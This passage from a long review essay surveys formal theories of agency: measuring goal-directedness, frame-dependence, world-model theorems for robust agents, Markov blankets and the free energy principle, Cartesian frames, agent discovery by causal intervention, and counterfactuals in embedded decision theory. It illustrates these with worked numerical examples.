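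In another run, the object changed course between balloons. It scored 92.1 as an agent with a single fixed goal and 64.5 as a device, where lower is better. When the researchers added agents that sometimes switch goals, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the object was classified as an agent instead. Its behaviour was the same both times, so the classification depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

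More data doesn't always remove this dependence. Suppose that a thermostat's shortest device description is two bits shorter than its shortest agent description, and that both predict its behaviour perfectly. The probability that it is an agent then stays near 0.2 however long anyone watches, because each new reading fits both descriptions equally well. In another programming language, the agent description might be two bits shorter instead, and the probability would be near 0.8. McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems in this way. The method compares how simple the descriptions are, not whether they exist, so their theorem does not refute it. But the theorem does mean that the priors alone determine the probability in cases like the thermostat.

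### Fine-grained goals and frames of reference

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively because goals can always be more specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. In general, adding a condition to the description of one goal gives the description of another. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. If the player always wins in under an hour, the record of matches fits both goals.

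An experimenter can distinguish any two such goals, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese or making it wait. But there is always a finer distinction to draw, and some questions about the mouse's goal seem to have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would be satisfied with legal rights to the cheese, and nothing in a mouse could settle that question. They also point out that a system's goal may depend partly on its surroundings. A mouse might detect only that something is yellow and still be looking for cheese, because cheese is the yellow thing in its environment.

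This is a good argument against perfectly precise goals, but a weak one against objectivity. A cloud has no exact edge, yet it is still a fact that it is over the sea and not the hills. Likewise, the mouse may run to cheese and ignore pebbles, whatever anyone decides about legal rights. If its surroundings help determine its goal, they are matters of fact too. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They deny only that a score shows more than how well a model fits a system.

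*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that an observer can't apply any of four conditions for agency without a prior commitment. An agent must have a boundary, but the observer can usually draw it in several places. It must be the source of its own actions, but in a causal model, whether it is can depend on the choice of variables. It must have a goal, but a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so the observer needs a further principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. It must also adapt, and the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A thermostat adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule linking input to output has to change. The paper calls these four commitments together a reference frame.

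Abel and colleagues are probably right that some such choices are unavoidable, since an observer had to make several before the heater control could have any goal. They also call the choices arbitrary, but some choices can be better than others even when an observer has to make one. For example, a frame in which a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock doesn't help anyone predict anything. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should select a frame, but mention predictive power as a candidate.

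A property can also be relative to a frame and still be exact. If someone walks forward in a train travelling at 100 km/h, their speed might be 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are matters of fact. Likewise, once an observer has fixed the descriptions and their weights, the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives a single probability. Once someone has proposed a POMDP and an interpretation map, the heater control either passes or fails.

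Physics also has a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and quantities that are the same in all frames. The theory of agency so far lacks both, and Abel and colleagues cannot supply them because they have not yet defined a frame mathematically. One place to look for quantities that are the same in all frames is the set of interpretations that a system allows. We need not adopt any particular interpretation of the heater control, but which interpretations are possible depends only on how it works. We cannot interpret it as tracking persistent weather through an unreliable sensor, but we might be able to interpret a control with more memory that way.

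### Goals as dispositions

Tugby defends the idea that goal-directedness belongs to the system by comparing it with dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and a system can have a goal it never reaches. This is a problem for anyone who defines goals by the outcomes a system tends to bring about. In an example Tugby takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse ever comes out. Its crouching would look the same if it were waiting for a bird.

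The natural repair is to say that the cat would pursue and catch a mouse if one appeared, but this counterfactual can be false even while the cat is waiting for a mouse. Suppose that if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would bring out some salmon and the cat would forget the mouse. Philosophers of dispositions know the same problem from the example of a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever anything touches it, so that no current would flow if someone touched the wire.

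The definition could further require the cat's state of mind to stay the same while it hunts. This deals with the salmon, but not with obstacles outside the animal, such as confusing shadows that make a hawk miss its prey every time. The definition can also attribute a goal the animal doesn't have. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching at the hole to get cream. The list of obstacles and distractions to exclude would be endless, and excluding "whatever prevents success" would make the definition empty, since any system reaches any outcome unless something prevents it.

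Tugby suggests reversing the explanation, without claiming that every counterfactual definition must fail. Goal-directedness may be a real property, of the kind some philosophers call a power, and the counterfactuals would be symptoms of it. It would differ from simpler powers in having Nagel's two signs, plasticity and persistence. Because powers come in degrees, goal-directedness could too. Tugby leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be to count as goal-directed, and doubts whether the account can cover impossible goals, such as building a perpetual motion machine.

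This view is closer to the frame-dependent one than it first appears. Speakers decide how hard a knock to use as the test of fragility, but whether a glass breaks under that knock doesn't depend on their decision. Tugby's account is less helpful for finding out which goal a system has. One example is a bird of prey that wants to kill but regularly only wounds. Its attacks fit the goal of wounding just as well, and calling the real goal a power does not tell an observer which of the two powers the bird has. To learn that, the observer would have to find out what guides the bird as it aims.

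## Does goal-directed behaviour require an internal model of the world?

A bird of prey may use a model in its brain to predict where its prey will go. Could someone establish this from how well the bird hunts, without examining its brain? In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, calls the claim that it does "a pre-formal conjecture", because its terms still lack exact definitions.

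*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) gave a more definite version. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Wentworth would like to prove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process must accept a fairly broad range of problems and return plans that solve them, though it need not list every possible action. The world model must take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Both must be distinct parts that interact with the rest of the system only in these ways. A thermostat has neither part. Someone can change its set temperature, but nothing inside it works out a plan for reaching the new one.

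Dovetail is interested in the question because of AI safety. If the conjecture is mostly true, an observer could tell from a system's behaviour alone that it must be at least somewhat agent-like inside. If it is false, some systems may perform reliably in many environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous.

### Lookup tables

The conjecture fails if the system can be unlimited in size. A table could list every possible sequence of observations and, next to each, the action that a perfect planner would take. A machine that only reads from this table would behave exactly like the planner, but it would have no search process and no component that can be queried about the world.

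If the machine receives one of two observations at each step, such a table needs 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ rows to cover 100 steps, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so a limit on size excludes it. A smaller system can match the planner only by exploiting regularities in the planner's choices, and researchers hope that the most compact way of doing so will resemble planning. Another remedy is to test the system in environments for which the table has no rows.

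A size limit is not enough if the environments are too simple. A very short rule, keeping one hand on the left wall, gets a walker through any maze without loops.

Readers of Wentworth's essay suggested other counterexamples. One was a virus, which steers a large population towards coughing although it has no model of anything. One reply was that a virus does not do this robustly unless it evolves, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. Natural selection is a harder case because it fits organisms to their surroundings very robustly. One could call the organisms' DNA a model and the selection of mates and offspring a search, but neither is a distinct part of the kind Wentworth wants.

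### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem usually summarised by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator responds to the system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy.

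Suppose the regulator sometimes chooses at random between two responses to the same state. If they lead to different outcomes, always choosing one of them would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator is not the best possible. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop either one without changing the outcome. So there is always a best regulator that gives one fixed response to each state. The "model" in the slogan is this assignment of responses to states.

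Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the assignment can be trivial. For example, the amount of daylight in a room depends on the weather and on the position of a blind. If the blind is always shut, the room is always dark, so its light level is completely predictable. But the blind's position is the same in all weather, so it carries no information about the weather. A lamp that brightens whenever clouds gather could keep the light just as steady, and its settings would carry information about the weather, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer the lamp to the blind.

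### Finding a doctor's switch points

Richens and Everitt come closer to showing that goal-directed behaviour needs a world model, by requiring the agent to succeed under many changes to its environment. Their agent makes a single decision, which they represent in a causal influence diagram with a known utility function. An experimenter then makes *local interventions*, each of which replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, for example by setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount or swapping yes and no. The experimenter can also hide some of the agent's observations, or choose among interventions at random with stated probabilities.

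The experimenter tells the agent about each intervention, and the agent chooses a policy for it. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible in the changed environment. Suppose this regret is never more than δ. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments where no single decision is always best, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. Its errors are proportional to δ when δ is small, and disappear when δ is 0. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

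The proof works by finding points where the agent changes its decision. Levine illustrates this with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. For a numerical version, suppose an infection has two strains. Treatment A cures only strain 1, treatment B cures only strain 2, and a cure has utility 1. Vaccination affects which strain a patient catches, but the doctor can see neither the strain nor the patient's vaccination record. The experimenter wants to know p, the probability that a vaccinated patient has strain 1, but can observe only what the doctor prescribes.

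When the experimenter vaccinates everyone, the doctor prescribes A, so p must be at least ½. The experimenter then announces a mixture. With probability q, the patient is an ordinary vaccinated patient, and with probability 1 − q the experimenter sets the strain to 2. The probabilities of a cure are

A: qp

B: q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

These are equal when qp = ½. The doctor prescribes A when q is close to 1 and switches to B once q falls below 1/(2p). If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

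Two more switch points complete the model. Where the doctor initially prefers B, the experimenter mixes in patients with strain 1 instead.

| Experimenter's intervention | First choice | Switch point | Probability of strain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | A | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Vaccinate nobody | B | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Leave vaccination as it is | A | 0.833 | 0.6 |

Vaccination affects the strain, since the first two probabilities differ. The third probability is 0.8v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.6, where v is the proportion of patients who are normally vaccinated, so v = 0.6. The three switches were enough to recover the whole model, even though the doctor never stated a probability.

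An imperfect doctor makes the results less precise. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch may come at any point where the two cure rates are within 0.05 of each other. The experimenter's estimate of p could then be anything from 0.76 to 0.84, and a vaccine that changed the probability of strain 1 by only one or two percentage points could go unnoticed.

The theorem also implies that an agent can become robust only if its training provides enough information to determine the causal model. Correlations alone are usually not enough, because they fit several causal structures.

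Levine's thermostat is not robust to a change of device, because it makes a cold room colder when it controls an air conditioner. A controller that worked with either a heater or an air conditioner would have to switch the heater on in a cold room and the air conditioner off. Someone who knew its goal and saw both responses could work out which device warms the room. But two lines of code can produce these responses, so an agent may be very simple even if we can recover a causal model from it.

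### Agents that act on the world they model

Strictly speaking, Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover the thermostat. They assume that the agent's decision does not change any variable that affects its utility. This holds for the doctor, whose prescription cannot change which strain the patient has, but it fails for a thermostat, which works by changing the temperature, and for almost any agent that acts over a period of time.

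Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that transforms products. Their method extracts the causal model from optimal policies, which few real agents have.

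Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow for such actions in another way, by changing the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are chains of up to n sub-goals, to be achieved in order, or choices between such chains. On every goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

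√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a given δ, the error therefore falls as 1/√n.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on how often an action will succeed. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push. Its goal is either to press a left button and then have at most k of ten pushes succeed, or to press a right button and then have more than k succeed. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal robot therefore presses the right button for every k up to 6 and the left button from 7 onwards. From this switch, an observer can infer that the door opens about two thirds of the time. With 100 pushes, the switch comes between k = 69 and k = 70, which gives a better estimate.

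Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button takes one more, so a hundred pushes make a chain of 201 sub-goals. The maximum error for this chain is 0.046 if the robot is perfect. If the robot's probability of success is only a tenth of the highest possible, the maximum error is 0.145, but 10,000 pushes would reduce this to 0.015. Even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information about its environment if it meets this standard on long enough chains.

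An agent that needs only immediate results need not have a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the best policy for one-step goals can't be used to bound any transition probability. For example, a robot can know that pushing a door is more likely to work than pulling it without knowing how likely either is to work.

They also tried their method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however long they trained it, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still fairly accurate, and their average error again fell as 1/√n. Nayebi (2026) has since proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that low average regret is enough for a guarantee, even for agents that choose partly at random.

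*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler bets also work. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticky door, three successes in a row have probability 0.343, one failure has probability 0.3, and four successes in a row have probability 0.24. The best robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices show that the door opens with a probability between 0.68 and 0.73. With such goals, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

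Cifuentes also extends the 2025 theorem to agents that cannot see the state of their environment, even if all states look the same. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door as many times as it needs to. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, between the two bets. The goals also refer to states that the agent cannot see, so it may succeed without finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world.

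### Is the model inside the agent?

A large enough lookup table could pass all these tests, and an observer could recover the same model from it. The theorems show that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. As Levine notes, Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents that model. Richens and colleagues do not claim that their agent uses the model to plan. Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem "zero credit" because it concerns only behaviour, and most of these results would fail by his standard for the same reason. None of them shows that the agent contains a search process.

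These results establish more than an interpretation map, because the recovered model describes the agent's real environment, while an interpretation map may assign a system false beliefs about an imaginary world. Richens and colleagues also present their theorem as evidence against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation because the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that an agent with such general abilities must learn about its environment, but Brooks could accept this and still deny that the agent contains an explicit representation.

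One reader of Wentworth's essay described a planner that never stores an overall model of the world. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Generate some possible world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the available data.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of these worlds, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

The reader expected this to reach the same plan as an agent that first settles its beliefs and then searches, but with more computation. If so, good performance alone cannot prove that modelling and planning are separate parts. The reader suggested trying to prove instead that the most *efficient* planner must separate them.

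Kaelbling and colleagues showed that an agent can act well by keeping a belief state, but not that it has to keep one. Nayebi showed that an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and both histories end with the same observation. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way. If the two histories are equally common, it will be right half the time, while an agent that can tell them apart will be right 90% of the time.

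This applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test, and it leaves open what form the memory takes. In most of the earlier theorems, the agent also receives a description of its goal or of the intervention. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent sees only its own history, so any information about which world it is in has to be in its memory.

Nayebi also shows that perfect transition probabilities leave some questions about the world unanswered. Suppose pushing the door works with probability 0.7 and so does pulling it. These numbers don't determine whether a pull would have worked when a push failed. It might always have worked, if the door sticks in only one direction at a time, or only some of the time.

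All these theorems place the agent outside the environment it models. Richens and Everitt's interventions can change the strain or hide the doctor's observations, but they cannot change the doctor's decision. The robot's transition probabilities describe the door but not the robot's own memory, which a falling door could damage. To apply any of the theorems to a physical system, an observer must already know which events are the agent's observations and actions.

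## Where does an agent end and its world begin?

An engineer who builds a robot can say which wires carry its observations and which carry its actions, but nobody can do this in advance for a bacterium or a company. Both are made of the same kinds of parts as their surroundings, and the laws of physics include no concept of an agent. An observer who starts from a complete physical description has to find a boundary in it or choose one.

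Conway's Game of Life is a simple world in which to try this. It is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells, with three in a row, one above the right-hand end of the row, and one diagonally up and to the left of that. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell to the right and one cell down. *Emergence Explained* points out that the rules only switch single cells on and off, and that no part of them describes a glider.

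The glider has no obvious boundary. A boundary around its five live cells leaves out the dead cells next to them, some of which are about to come alive. A wider boundary that includes every dead cell touching a live one contains 22 cells, and another 24 cells touch those. Cool and colleagues report that in 2014 Randall Beer classified all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible disturbances to a glider by how they change its form, handedness and direction. That number fits the wider boundary. Only 17 cells touch the live ones, so the narrower boundary would have given 2¹⁷ (131,072) disturbances.

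The creatures in Lenia have even less definite edges. Their cells respond to other cells some distance away, so a creature starts to turn before a hidden region covers any of its body. Cool and colleagues say that nothing defines in advance where a creature begins and ends.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a statistical definition of a boundary. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Judea Pearl introduced it to identify all the variables that matter for drawing conclusions about a chosen set. Let μ be the internal variables, η the external ones and b the variables between them. Then b is a Markov blanket if

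P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) · P(η | b)

Someone who knows the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. In the heater control example, the blanket is the sensor reading, which the weather affects and which in turn affects the heater. The heater tends to run in cold weather, but among hours with the same reading, the weather gives no further information about whether the heater is running.

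*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) divides an agent's blanket into sensory states, which the outside acts on, and active states, which the inside acts on. In an animal, these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles.

Keeping the inside and outside apart does not guarantee a blanket. Suppose someone tosses a coin every second and shows the result on a board. A clerk indoors and a clerk outdoors each write down what the board showed one second earlier. Their notes always match, although they never communicate, and what the board shows now does not explain the match. The board's whole history is therefore a blanket between them, but its present state is not. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) accordingly states the condition for paths, meaning the histories of the variables, rather than for their states at one moment.

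The condition on paths can be checked in the Game of Life. Suppose each cell starts alive or dead by a separate coin toss. A ring one cell thick around some region is not a blanket, because a cell in it can have neighbours on both sides. If a dead cell in the ring has no live neighbours within the ring and comes alive, it must have had three live neighbours on the two sides combined. An observer who learns that two were inside then knows that one was outside. In a ring two cells thick, no cell touches both sides, so the ring's history is a blanket, with the outer layer sensory and the inner layer active.

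However, this calculation doesn't depend on the glider. The same ring works around an empty patch of grid or half a glider, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish the glider from any other region. The glider also soon moves out through the ring.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proves a related result for an automaton simulated inside a world with local rules, such as the Game of Life. If the automaton's boundary coincides with its inputs and outputs, the automaton is equivalent to a policy acting in a POMDP. Observations and actions can therefore exist in a world whose rules don't label them, but someone still has to choose which part of the world to treat as the automaton.

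The inside, the ring and the outside form a partition of the grid, meaning that they cover all of it without overlapping. Andrew Critch (2022) and Abram Demski (2025) have also treated partitions mathematically. Critch's boundaries are Markov blankets that need to hold only approximately. This matters because some influences bypass real boundaries. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of X-rays and gravity, which act on neurons without first passing through the sense organs.

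### What the free energy principle adds

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle uses the blanket to attribute beliefs to whatever is inside it. Each state of the blanket corresponds to a typical internal state and a probability distribution over external states. A theorist can therefore treat the internal state as representing that distribution, as if the inside had inferred what is outside. Aguilera and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), summarise the principle as the claim that any dynamical system can be interpreted as making Bayesian inferences about its surroundings.

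"Free energy" here is a score for beliefs, and lower scores are better. In Levine's presentation, the free energy of a belief q after an observation x is

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact Bayesian belief) − log P(x)

The first term measures how far q is from the belief Bayes's rule gives, and is zero if they are the same. The second is the surprise of the observation. The heater control's sensor reads "cold" half the time, so the surprise of that reading is 0.69. An agent that updates correctly, to a 0.8 probability of cold weather, has a free energy of 0.69, while one that ignores the reading and stays at 0.5 has 0.92.

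Active inference extends this idea to action by adding a goal distribution, which describes what the agent would like to observe. In Levine's example, the goal is a normal body temperature, so the creature counts being cold as a surprise and reaches for a coat. An old objection is that an agent that only avoided surprise would shut itself in a dark, quiet room. The goal distribution helps answer this, as does a term in the score that favours informative observations. Levine's version assumes the division between agent and world, whereas Friston's theory relies on the blanket to provide it.

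### Do living things have blankets?

Aguilera and colleagues checked the principle's requirements in very simple noisy systems, whose variables influence one another weakly and linearly, and found that the blanket condition holds only in a very narrow range of cases. The system must lack asymmetries between perception and action, which is highly unusual for a living thing. Its behaviour can be interpreted as inference only if it is also effectively decoupled from the history of its interactions. The two clerks fail for a similar reason, since their notes depend on past events that the board no longer shows.

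*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the problem to the principle's origins. The principle's intuitions came from networks without loops, where a simple rule identifies the blanket from the connections. But organisms and their surroundings act on each other, which creates loops.

Defenders reply in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, and that one can measure how far a system departs from the strict condition. This reply may work for a bacterium, which has a huge number of variables. But if essentially every physical system has blankets, as the paper argues, then a sand dune has them too, and having a blanket is not evidence that a system is an agent.

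Bruineberg and colleagues make a more philosophical objection. According to *The empire strikes back* (2021), they distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a modeller draw inferences in a network, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the boundaries of real things. They complain that writers use the respectability of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets. The paper replies that both are Markov blankets, one in static inference and the other in random dynamics, and that the whole principle can be read as a modelling tool. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings.

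The reply is correct that the two-cell ring mathematically separates the inside from the outside, regardless of the observer. But the theorist chose to draw the ring there, and a modelling tool does not determine where it should go.

There are many boundaries to choose from, because blankets can be nested. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes blankets around cells, around whole organisms and perhaps around colonies. A boundary also need not follow the skin. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* asks where it lies when a skilled craftsman works with specialised tools.

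### When the matter changes

An organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, so a blanket defined as a fixed set of particles would soon surround something else. In a 2013 particle simulation, Friston calculated a new blanket at each step, based on which particles were influencing which. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) objects that Friston gave no argument for why the blankets at successive steps belong to the same entity. The method also doesn't specify what happens when two blankets collide.

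After eight steps in the Game of Life, none of a glider's five live cells is one of the original five. An observer can still follow the glider by its shape, but is then using the shape rather than the Markov blanket to identify it as the same glider.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket's path, so two objects can be of the same type even if they share no matter. The paper notes that the definition is specific to an environment, so a glider on an empty grid and one in a crowd might count as different types. The definition also doesn't distinguish individuals of the same type, so it can't be used to tell which of two identical gliders is which after they pass close to each other.

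Another approach ignores the cells. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) describes simulations on boards of 15 by 15 cells, each starting with two known patterns, such as gliders, facing each other. The researchers recorded only the types of pattern present at the start and after 1,000 steps, not their positions. The results suggest that the patterns have dynamics of their own, which may even be decoupled from those of the cells. This is some evidence that a glider is a natural unit of description. It does not show how to find such units, because the researchers took their list of patterns from existing knowledge of the game.

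### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do not look for the boundary in the matter. They assume that an agent can choose freely among some options, and study how the choices change when the boundary moves. A Cartesian frame has three parts:

- a set A of options for the agent;
- a set E of options for the environment;
- a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair of options.

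An earlier set of slides, Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020), uses the example of an agent who may carry an umbrella. The environment's options are rain and sun, and there are four possible worlds:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | wet day, umbrella | dry day, umbrella |
| Leave | wet day, no umbrella | dry day, no umbrella |

The framework has no sensors, so it defines observation through choice. An agent can observe whether something is the case if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the thing is the case and the second when it is not. With only these two rows, rain is not observable, because neither row leads to an umbrella on a wet day and no umbrella on a dry one. An agent that sees rain through the window but cannot act on what it sees does not observe the rain in the formal sense.

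Now add two options:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry only if it rains | wet day, umbrella | dry day, no umbrella |
| Carry only if it is sunny | wet day, no umbrella | dry day, umbrella |

The four rows now cover every way of matching a choice to the weather. For any two options, the agent can follow one in rain and the other in sun, so rain is observable.

Garrabrant also calls something controllable if the agent has one option that guarantees it and another that prevents it. Carrying the umbrella is controllable in both versions. The agent can never observe what it controls in this sense, because it would then have the option "leave the umbrella if I am carrying it, and carry it if I am not", which is impossible to carry out.

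The boundary can move over time. In Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. At the start, Zoe's digit is not observable for Yosef, because his first digit cannot depend on it. Once Yosef has chosen the first digit, that choice can be moved into the environment. The remaining agent chooses only the third digit but can base that choice on both earlier digits, so it controls less than Yosef did at the start and observes more.

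The same operation can split up a team. For one player, the rest of the team is part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count both the player and the team as agents, and call the player a subagent of the team. A driver who has committed to avoiding a country road has fewer options in the same environment, and is also a subagent of the driver before the commitment.

The framework omits probability and utility, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later work, so a frame shows what an agent could do but not what it should do. The larger omission is computation. In the framework, an agent that can observe each of several facts can also observe any combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not". An agent that can read the digits of a 600-digit number can therefore observe at once whether its smallest prime factor ends in 3. A real agent would have to work this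 out, using time and materials from the world it is in. *Time in Cartesian Frames* calls it "a major open problem" to connect the framework with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows.

A frame cannot distinguish the glider from other sets of cells either. There are 2²², or about 4.2 million, ways to fill the glider's 22 cells. A theorist can treat these as the agent's options and the ways to fill all the other cells as the environment's. But any other 22 cells, including an empty patch, give a frame with just as many options. The glider also follows a fixed rule and does not choose how its cells are filled, so whoever views it as an agent has to supply the assumption that it chooses freely.

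### Testing for an agent by changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding agents by experiment. They note that Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't determine which part of the system is the agent, although Flint describes how separable such a part may be. By their own definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

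Their main example is a mouse on ice with cheese to one side. The mouse chooses a direction, goes that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Aiming right succeeds with probability

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70

and aiming left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse aims right. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts to aim left, its choice depends on the consequences. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way should have the same effect.

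To formalise this, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second one, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism of its position is the slipperiness of the ice. The experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether another responds, with the rest held fixed.

Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is, which confirms that it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to another variable's mechanism in this way, and the variable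 that the decision responds to for its own sake is a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, which few animals do. A mouse that doesn't notice the change, or needs more trials to learn it, could fail the test even though it wants the cheese.

The boundary the test finds can also include the process that created a system. A thermostat does not adapt when it is wired to a cooler, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a fixed policy that a program learned by trial and error usually fails the test on its own, while the training process passes.

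Before the experiments can begin, a person has to list the variables and provide a procedure for measuring and setting each one. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, someone must also mark by hand whether each variable is a mechanism, with only yes or no as options. If the list leaves out the agent's true utility, the method labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead, and if a decision is missing, it labels the decision's effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels are relative to a frame, much as Abel and colleagues argue for agency in general.

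The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the description is. In one kind of learning system, a *critic* predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* picks the action with the highest prediction. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed description of this system and one in a coarser description, and Kenton and colleagues consider both correct. It also finds a single agent when a human and a robot share a utility function. They consider this result an error because the case violates one of their assumptions. In a Cartesian frame, however, a team can be an agent.

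The glider fails their test. Beer's classification shows that a disturbance can turn it, but the glider is then responding to the state of nearby cells, not to a change in the consequences of its movement. Suppose someone changes the rule for a distant part of the grid so that gliders that reach it disappear. The glider's cells still follow their own rule, and it flies straight in. But if a hobbyist has been choosing starting patterns so that gliders hit a target, and learns of the new rule, the hobbyist would aim the gliders around that part of the grid. The hobbyist and the glider together therefore pass the test.

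## How can an agent weigh actions that it can prove it will not take?

Once someone has settled which part of the world is the agent, the agent still has to choose. Decision theorists usually write the choice as

best action = argmax f(a)

where f(a) is the utility that action a leads to, and "argmax" means the action that makes f(a) largest. The formula needs f to have a value for every action. Alexei, outside his video game, has such a function, but Emmy, inside her world, does not. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the difficulty for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. To learn what the other actions would have led to, one has to construct a world in which a deterministic program does something that it does not do.

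### Zero divided by zero

One way to construct f is with conditional probabilities. If A is the statement that the agent does a certain action, and B is a possible result, then

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

An agent that is certain it will not do A gives probability 0 to A, and also to A and B together, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Standard Bayesian theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program will output, so every agent that knows its own program has this problem with all actions except the one it will take. Demski and Garrabrant add that a more limited reasoner can have the same problem if it works out what it is about to do.

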